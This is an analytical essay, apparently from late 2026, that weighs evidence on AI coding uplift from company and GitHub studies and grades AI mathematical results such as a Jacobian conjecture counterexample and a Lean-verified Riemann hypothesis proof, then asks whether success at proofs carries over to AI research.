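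Code that works well but that nobody much needed is a bigger worry. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to show the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. His colleague Nate Rush thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Together these corrections reduce the factor of eight to about 2.7. Kwa's formulas then give an uplift between 1.5 and 1.8 as σ goes from 2 to 0.5, while his central estimate is about 2.5. The argument makes it hard to maintain that all the extra code achieves almost nothing, but whether the uplift is above 2 depends on the quality of code that only Anthropic can inspect.

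### Where the extra code goes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and active developers produced 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

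Some of that increase had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not adopted yet, give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to general changes over time instead of AI. Even on their preferred estimate, each developer produced about one and a half times as many pull requests at a company where AI wrote nine tenths of them.

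People don't seem to have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewing did come under strain, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure wouldn't detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands any more.

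Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work all the way to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Adding up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, they found these increases:

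| Stage | Output with AI, where 1 is the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Press coverage usually compares the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases. The autocomplete effect comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent effects come from 2025, so the figures don't track a single group of developers through both. The release figure also leaves out unattended agents, because they can't publish releases. Each developer counts equally, however little they program. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but only 62% in the most active quarter, who probably resemble engineers at an AI company more closely. However, counting releases could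 miss some real progress, because a release can contain more than it used to.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. This is weak evidence about AI research, because an AI laboratory doesn't need app customers. The gains lost between writing code and releasing it are more relevant, because research code also has to pass through testing and human judgement before it improves a model.

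Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to these losses and got an elasticity of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In that model, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59% if people there worked as before. An elasticity this low is hard to reconcile with Kwa's argument. In his table, at σ = 0.3, eight times as much code requires coding to have become about 114 times faster, with researchers spending 3.5% of their time on it. He rejects such values as implausible and concludes that code must be a better substitute. But the low elasticity could equally be right, if people at Anthropic write a lot of code that isn't worth much. The estimate from Demirer and colleagues gives some support to Rush's larger discount, but it doesn't refute Kwa, because the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing and they call their model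 highly stylised.

These bottlenecks need not last. Agents already help at later stages than autocomplete did, and Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's suggestion that companies move staff to the stages where work piles up. Better models also seem to matter more than practice. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits declined and levelled off through the summer of 2025, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. However, Demirer and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice, because each new model arrived while developers were using AI more anyway. If they are right that better models matter more, uplift will keep rising as models improve, which Amodei's argument requires. Both studies' estimates would then probably be too low for late 2026, since one follows developers only to December 2025 and the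 other to April 2026.

### The best case so far

The most impressive example is the port of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

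The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner ran them in four groups of 16, and each set of changes went through two hostile reviews. The code did not compile at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. The whole job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. If that team had three engineers, their combined working time would have been more than 50 times that of the one person who supervised the agents.

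Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of this in his own installation (Willison, 2026).

But a port is about as favourable to AI as a large software job can be. The old program specifies exactly what the new one must do, and agents can translate many files at the same time. Willison notes that Bun also had a test suite with a million assertions that didn't depend on the language, so the same tests worked on the Rust code. Even so, Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting how they worked. Researchers seldom have a finished answer to copy or a million automatic checks. And because the team would probably never have done the port by hand, a fiftyfold gain on it doesn't make the team fifty times more productive.

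### From a share of code to a range for uplift

We can still get a usable estimate from a claim that AI writes X% of the code if we have more information. Here is the calculation for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

1. Replace the share with the rise in output per person. A 90% share implies ten times as much code only if people still write as much by hand as before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it went with little more than twice as many lines per developer. Anthropic's figure is 8.
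2. Discount for wordiness and for code of little value. Rush's corrections leave 2.7, and no correction leaves 8.
3. Raise the result to the power of the share of time that coding took before AI. With 30% and the heavy discount this gives 2.7^0.3, or about 1.3. With 50% and no discount it gives 2.8.
4. Allow for help with other work. If AI makes everything else up to 1.3 times faster, the top of the range rises to 3.2.
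5. Compare the range with something other than code. The 1.46 for pull requests and 1.3 for releases both fall in its lower part, though they come from other kinds of developers and mostly from older models.

The result is an uplift of roughly 1.3 to 3.2. A middle case, with Kwa's discount for wordiness and 40% of time spent coding, gives 1.8. These figures apply to a researcher's output, and AI progress would speed up by less because experiments also need compute. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) says someone would have to record the hours people spend prompting AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

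## Grading the mathematical results

Mathematics is the part of Amodei's argument that requires the least trust in his company, because anyone can check a published proof, while only Anthropic can inspect most of the code behind its productivity figures. It is also the part that has changed the most since he made the argument. In January 2026 he wrote only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems. In November a mathematician on his staff announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The results in between vary a great deal. Some settled questions that few people had looked at, and a few of the answers were already in the literature.

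### Five questions to put to a result

- Is it true, and who checked it? A company's announcement counts for less than a specialist's reading, or a computer check that outsiders have repeated.
- Is it new? A list of open problems records only what its compilers know. A model that has read far more papers than they have may find an old answer, which is useful but shows skill at searching more than at mathematics.
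- How much did people steer? One person may type in the problem and wait, while another chooses the approach, spots the dead ends and works alongside the model for weeks.
- How many attempts and how much money lie behind it? A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each of 1,000 problems will solve at least one of them 63% of the time. If the company announces only the success, nobody can tell that model from one that nearly always succeeds.
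- How hard had people tried before? A problem can stay open for 50 years because it is very hard, or because nobody cared about it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Much of the recent checking uses Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

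A proof in Lean is a program. For example, the proof that the square of an even number is even is a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the function returns the right kind of object for every input. If the function relies on another theorem, that theorem needs a checked proof too, and so on down to a few axioms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however many wrong versions came first. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

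A Lean file can still pass without proving what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes several ways this can happen. A user can add any statement as an axiom, even a false one, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A Lean command reveals both by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. A finished proof should use no axioms beyond three standard ones. Rute (2025) estimated on the Lean community's forum that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

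It is harder to check that the formal statement is the intended one, and this has to be done by a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Anyone can write a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, or even redefine the whole numbers so that an easy theorem looks like a famous one. The check is easiest when somebody else wrote the statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had put a statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, more than a year before the proof of November 2026 appeared. A tool called Comparator can then test whether a new theorem matches a trusted statement. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean software, the guarantee holds only if the kernel is correct and the submitted code does not escape from its sandbox.

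Mathematicians also still have to work out for themselves why a theorem holds, since Lean's kernel can confirm a proof that no one has read. They usually want to know the reasons because these help them prove other theorems.

### Erdős problems, unit distances and a short formula

Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of problems, ranging from famous conjectures to passing remarks. Early in 2026, AI systems began to settle some of them. Several solutions turned out to be in the literature already, and other problems had received very little study. Many of the answers were therefore correct but score poorly on novelty or on how hard people had already tried to solve the problem. AI mathematics was roughly at this stage when Amodei published his essay, so his cautious wording was appropriate.

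The next result was much stronger. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one centimetre apart when n points are marked on a sheet of paper. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant, so the number grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős raised the question in 1946, and mathematicians long believed that no arrangement does essentially better than such a grid. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this, as NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) recounts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first time a language model resolved a "somewhat famous" problem. But the model was internal, so outsiders couldn't rerun it to see how often it succeeds.

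The July result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, mentions the problem without naming it in a podcast episode about AI research, saying that mathematicians had failed to solve it for 87 years. The conjecture is about maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens or folds space locally. The conjecture is that another polynomial map then reverses it completely.

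Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked Claude Fable 5 about the conjecture during the football World Cup final, and then posted a counterexample short enough for a tweet. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. A reader can confirm the three values by hand in a few minutes, and NDTV reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, also checked the counterexample. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math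 Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains.

The Jacobian result does well on almost every question. Anyone can check it, the human steering seems to have been slight, and the public could use the model that found it. But in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" beyond there being a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people. He is right that finding one formula is different from building a theory. However, a machine could not have found this one by trying every possibility. Three polynomials in three variables of degree up to seven have 360 coefficients in total, and even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 combinations. Claude must have narrowed the search. It is less clear how hard people had looked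 for a counterexample, because much of the recorded effort went into trying to prove the conjecture.

### Benchmarks of known and unknown answers

A benchmark score counts a model's failures, which reports of individual successes leave out. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the tier, because Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of all its problems. The revision reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty answers may have lowered the early models' scores by a few points, but they can explain at most a small part of the rise.

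Tier 4 problems have answers that their authors already know, and a model needs to give only the answer. On a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set. This 3% score is the best available check on the headlines because it includes the failures and limits the spending. It doesn't show that AI can't solve the other 66, since a company that badly wants a particular result can spend far more on it. Some Erdős problems may also be harder than several of the famous ones that have been solved. Still, a rate close to one in 30 is a better starting estimate than expecting a model to solve any open problem it is given.

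### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time, with some quantity growing without limit.

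On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a breakdown when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, so a correct proof would settle the problem. The same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on similar breakdowns in fluid equations. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The timing suggests that the problem was ready to be solved and that earlier human work had contributed, at least to Alpöge and Buckmaster's results.

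Their near-tie also led to a quarrel. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded within days with a notice, *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). A Japanese explainer, 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), reports that the institute considers the Navier-Stokes problem apparently settled and lists it as "Active", which is separate from "Unsolved". But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarising a BBC report, says people have not yet verified the solution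 with the same confidence as the later Riemann proof. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians call the release "The Drop". Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the claimed theorem, and a specialist has to read any manuscript without a Lean proof. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 722 have passed the relevant check, so the total measures OpenAI's output more than confirmed mathematics.

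At least one idea from that day proved useful. Alpöge's timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as an OpenAI announcement. If so, the proof that brought Anthropic so much attention started from a competitor's result. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on OpenAI's manuscript, however, because Alpöge's code assumes nothing beyond Mathlib and so has to prove anything he borrowed.

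### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. For large enough s, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

The positions of those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to any number x is never much more than the square root of x, which is one million when x is a trillion. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming it was true.

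Claude had failed at the problem in the summer. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version to resolve the hypothesis, and that the model had instead increased the share of zeros known to satisfy it. Two staff mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, reviewed that work, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude's help.

#### The announcement and the checks

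On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his website, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Checking Alpöge's proof took a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed a joint statement. The version quoted by Mint (2026) reads, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct".

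The table lists each way the proof could have failed and what the checkers did about it. It draws on Mint, the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

| Possible failure | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Part of the code doesn't work | They compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| The proof has a gap or a hidden assumption | They confirmed that it relies on no additional unproven assumptions |
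| The theorem isn't Riemann's | Lean specialists reviewed the statement, and two separate tools matched the library's five main theorems to the claimed statements |
| The kernel has a bug | They ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof |
| The submitted code tampers with the checking | They checked an inert export of the proof, isolated from the original files |

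A few extra runs were unfinished on 22 November, including one that put the full export through Lean's own kernel again, according to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and found no errors. Few published theorems have had their logic checked so thoroughly. The proof could now be wrong only if several separately written programs all had bugs that let the same false step through.

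The checks apply only to the statements in the library. These cover the original Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but the result doesn't automatically extend to wider families. Axiom Math announced such an extension on 29 November. Its Lean code adds three axioms that stand for theorems in the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains.

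#### Who did what

Alpöge says he worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to the Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *Organizations verify Riemann hypothesis proof using Claude AI*. He holds a doctorate from Princeton, and after his first degree he said on television that he dreamed of solving this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

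His argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a branch of mathematics where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero m times over at every solution, in the sense that x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d can have at most d zeros counted in this way, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

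Alpöge writes that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. There he and Claude examined chains of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates the effect of a repeated zero. Claude then suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to control a sum over the prime powers up to X. Alpöge expects that suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says dozens of comparable moments followed. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense.

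Outsiders have only his word for this division of labour, and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper that profiled him. He has a reason to overstate Claude's share, since it is his employer's product, and a reason to understate it, since crediting Claude leaves less credit for him. By his account, the proof needed an expert to choose the direction and a model to pursue it much further than he could. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University describing the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Nobody has shown that the same model could have produced the proof with a less skilled user.

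A person may also have been close to a different proof. Hours after the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready.

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the number. On 23 November he said the number had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The 17 million lines of code were real, but many were unnecessary.

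Volunteers who analysed it found that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds up general theory that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the main theorems never use would have saved only about 8%, and the volunteers couldn't get the trimmed version to compile. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues released two rewritten versions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that crossed the old file boundaries, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with direction and advice from the people.

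The original proof takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November and found no errors. The size of the first version is therefore a poor measure of how deep the argument is. The rewrite is also some evidence about AI, since tidying a proof takes different skills from finding one. An online commenter claimed he had got about 70% of the way to his own short version using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. If that is true, shortening a known proof is already fairly cheap, though finding it may have cost vastly more.

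Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a very large number M but can't themselves be large. This is a powerful constraint, because a whole number divisible by M is either zero or at least as large as M. He prepared a written account with help from three companies' AI systems, but its second version ran to 265 pages and still lacked several proofs. Two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and no independent person has reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz.

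#### Mathematicians and the Clay Institute

Most of the criticism concerned the form of the release. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called it "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, and Brian Conrad of Stanford found it outrageous to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true and that the code doesn't explain this at all. These are serious objections to the proof as a contribution to mathematics, but being hard to read weakens it much less as evidence of what AI can do, because the kernel checks whether a proof is valid regardless of how readable it is.

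James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, told the BBC that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that if the proof is right and people come to understand it, it will be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports. People will be able to judge whether the proof contains ideas of that quality only once they can read it.

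The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance" but told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its "Unsolved" list to "Active", but it names the wrong mathematician as the author of the proof. The only Millennium prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the proof first appeared, so the lack of a prize here is no sign of doubt about the logic.

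#### The timing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day, while the price was falling towards the $83 the company had sold them for. According to Mint, AP reported that he finished late on 15 November and messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce it. In his note, Alpöge calls the timing "horrible", mentions "a constraint to respect" without explaining it, and says the cynical interpretation is false.

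Announcing before the share sale would have made more sense if the aim had been to raise more money from it. Outsiders still can't rule out that the announcement was meant to support the share price afterwards. Such a motive would not affect whether the theorem is true, but it is a reason for more care with everything the kernel can't check, such as how much Claude contributed and how much the work cost.

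### How far the record now exceeds January's

The mathematical evidence for the January argument consisted mostly of correct answers to minor or neglected questions. Since then, AI has disproved a conjecture from 1939 with a counterexample that anyone can check, and has played a large part in proving a hypothesis that generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove. These results are far stronger evidence than anything Amodei cited, judged by their truth, their novelty and the effort people had already put into the problems.

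Almost nobody expected a proof this year. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. In October Tao had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050. In a survey that Understanding AI cites, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

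Disclosure of attempts and computing use has improved much less. Anthropic disclosed the failed attempt of the summer, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published how many other famous problems its models tried and failed to solve, or how much computing the successes took. Both companies also employ excellent mathematicians who choose problems that look solvable. Results can look very different when somebody else chooses the problems and fixes the budget, as in Epoch's set, where models solved two of 68 problems.

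Famous results also do not show by themselves that AI is improving faster than before. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even during the period when AI was solving major problems. A steady rise in ability can still produce a cluster of famous results, because AI cannot solve such problems until it reaches the level they require, and then it can solve several within months of each other.

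## Judging whether success at proofs carries over to research and other fields

The theorems of 2026 support Amodei's dates only if proving theorems resembles doing AI research. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks it does. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier that year he would have guessed superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) was most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, draws the same inference in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects AI to start automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

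### Why AI research might suit AI better than mathematics does

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel, who writes that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. His examples are programming contests and well-defined mathematical problems. He thinks AI research has the same properties, because a company can measure whether a new training method produces a better model.

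Patel then argues that mathematicians want understanding, so they value one idea like group theory, the study of symmetry, more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know which methods work. He says that deep learning, the approach behind all current language models, has needed little new theory in the last fifteen years. The equivalent of working through many conjectures would therefore be enormously valuable in AI research. Current AI is also well suited to this work, since a model can keep trying for a very long time and combine ideas from many neighbouring fields.

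Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all language models use. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has a half-finished blog post on how people could have invented it two years earlier. The transformer's main component is attention, which lets a model processing one word draw directly on any other word in the text. Older networks read text in order and passed information from word to word, so each step had to wait for the one before. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention could carry information across long texts and let chips do more of the work in parallel. Someone who patiently tried combinations of known parts might have reached the transformer sooner. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the design from the simplest language models, one logical step at a time.

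The example makes it plausible that a huge advance can come without new theory, but it is much less informative about how hard the search would have been. A researcher in 2015 had many promising combinations to choose from and had to train a model to test each one, which is easy to overlook now that we know which combination succeeded.

Patel also paid for a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which he describes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. The transformer is therefore not a typical advance. AI may be even better suited to making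 typical advances, since filtering data takes a lot of trial and error and no expertise outside machine learning.

However, public datasets don't include the material that companies commission from lawyers, doctors and other experts. Patel used to raise this sort of objection himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* covers his earlier debate with Greenblatt, in which he took the sceptic's side on whether a shortage of expert data holds AI progress back.

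### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have concluded too much from AI's proofs, even about mathematics itself. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he describes mathematics as several kinds of work, which machines have been taking over one at a time. Computers took over numerical calculation in the 20th century, and software has largely taken over the manipulation of formulas in the last 40 years. AI is now starting to take over proof. Ord thinks that asking the right questions and opening new fields are more important, and that machines have not yet taken over either.

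He bases his argument about questions on how many there are. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but had to go through them all, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

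Ord argues that finding the question can easily be half the work or more, because a yes-or-no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, the question accounts for 99 of them. But bits of information are a poor measure of work, since the unit distance problem also had a one-bit answer and stayed open for 80 years.

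New fields are rarer, and Ord thinks they matter more. In the 19th century mathematicians began to study curved spaces, fractals and spaces of more than three dimensions. Euclid could have grasped the main ideas in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this kind of work, partly because nobody has a good benchmark for it. Without a benchmark there is also no good reward for training a model to do it.

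Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability, so a system can evidently go very far without them. This is a fair point about solving questions that somebody else has posed, but the system still depends on somebody to pose them. Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer began when Jarred Sumner, the programmer who created Bun, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Sumner is not a mathematician, but he didn't need expertise to ask because Riemann had already posed the question in 1859.

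AI research does have one standing question, which is how to get a better model from the same resources. But the possible changes to data, design and training method are as numerous as Ord's one-line statements, and no company can test them at random, so choosing among them takes research taste. The search is easier than Ord's because the feedback comes in degrees. Unlike a proof, which fails if it has a gap, a training run produces a score, so a researcher can build on a change that helped only slightly.

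Somebody still has to decide which measure to improve. Cindy Wu, whose comment Patel answers in his second piece, argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. Patel offers several. One is held-out loss, or how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

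Held-out loss is a very good measure for guiding pre-training, and companies have used it for years because it is automatic and precise. But they can't use it to judge whether a model can run a project for a month, which is closer to what today's models lack. Passing the relativity test would be strong evidence, but if every model fails, researchers can't use the test to judge which came closest.

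### What it costs to check an idea

Lean's kernel gives the same verdict on the same proof every time. A training run doesn't, since its result depends partly on random starting values and on the order of the data. Suppose that a change improves a score by d on average, and that repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of s. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

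16 × (s/d)²

runs of each version. If the improvement is as large as the noise, that is 16 runs of the old method and 16 of the new. If it is half as large, it is 64 of each. Progress that consists of many small improvements is therefore expensive to confirm, and an AI that proposes a thousand of them a day doesn't make the confirmation any cheaper.

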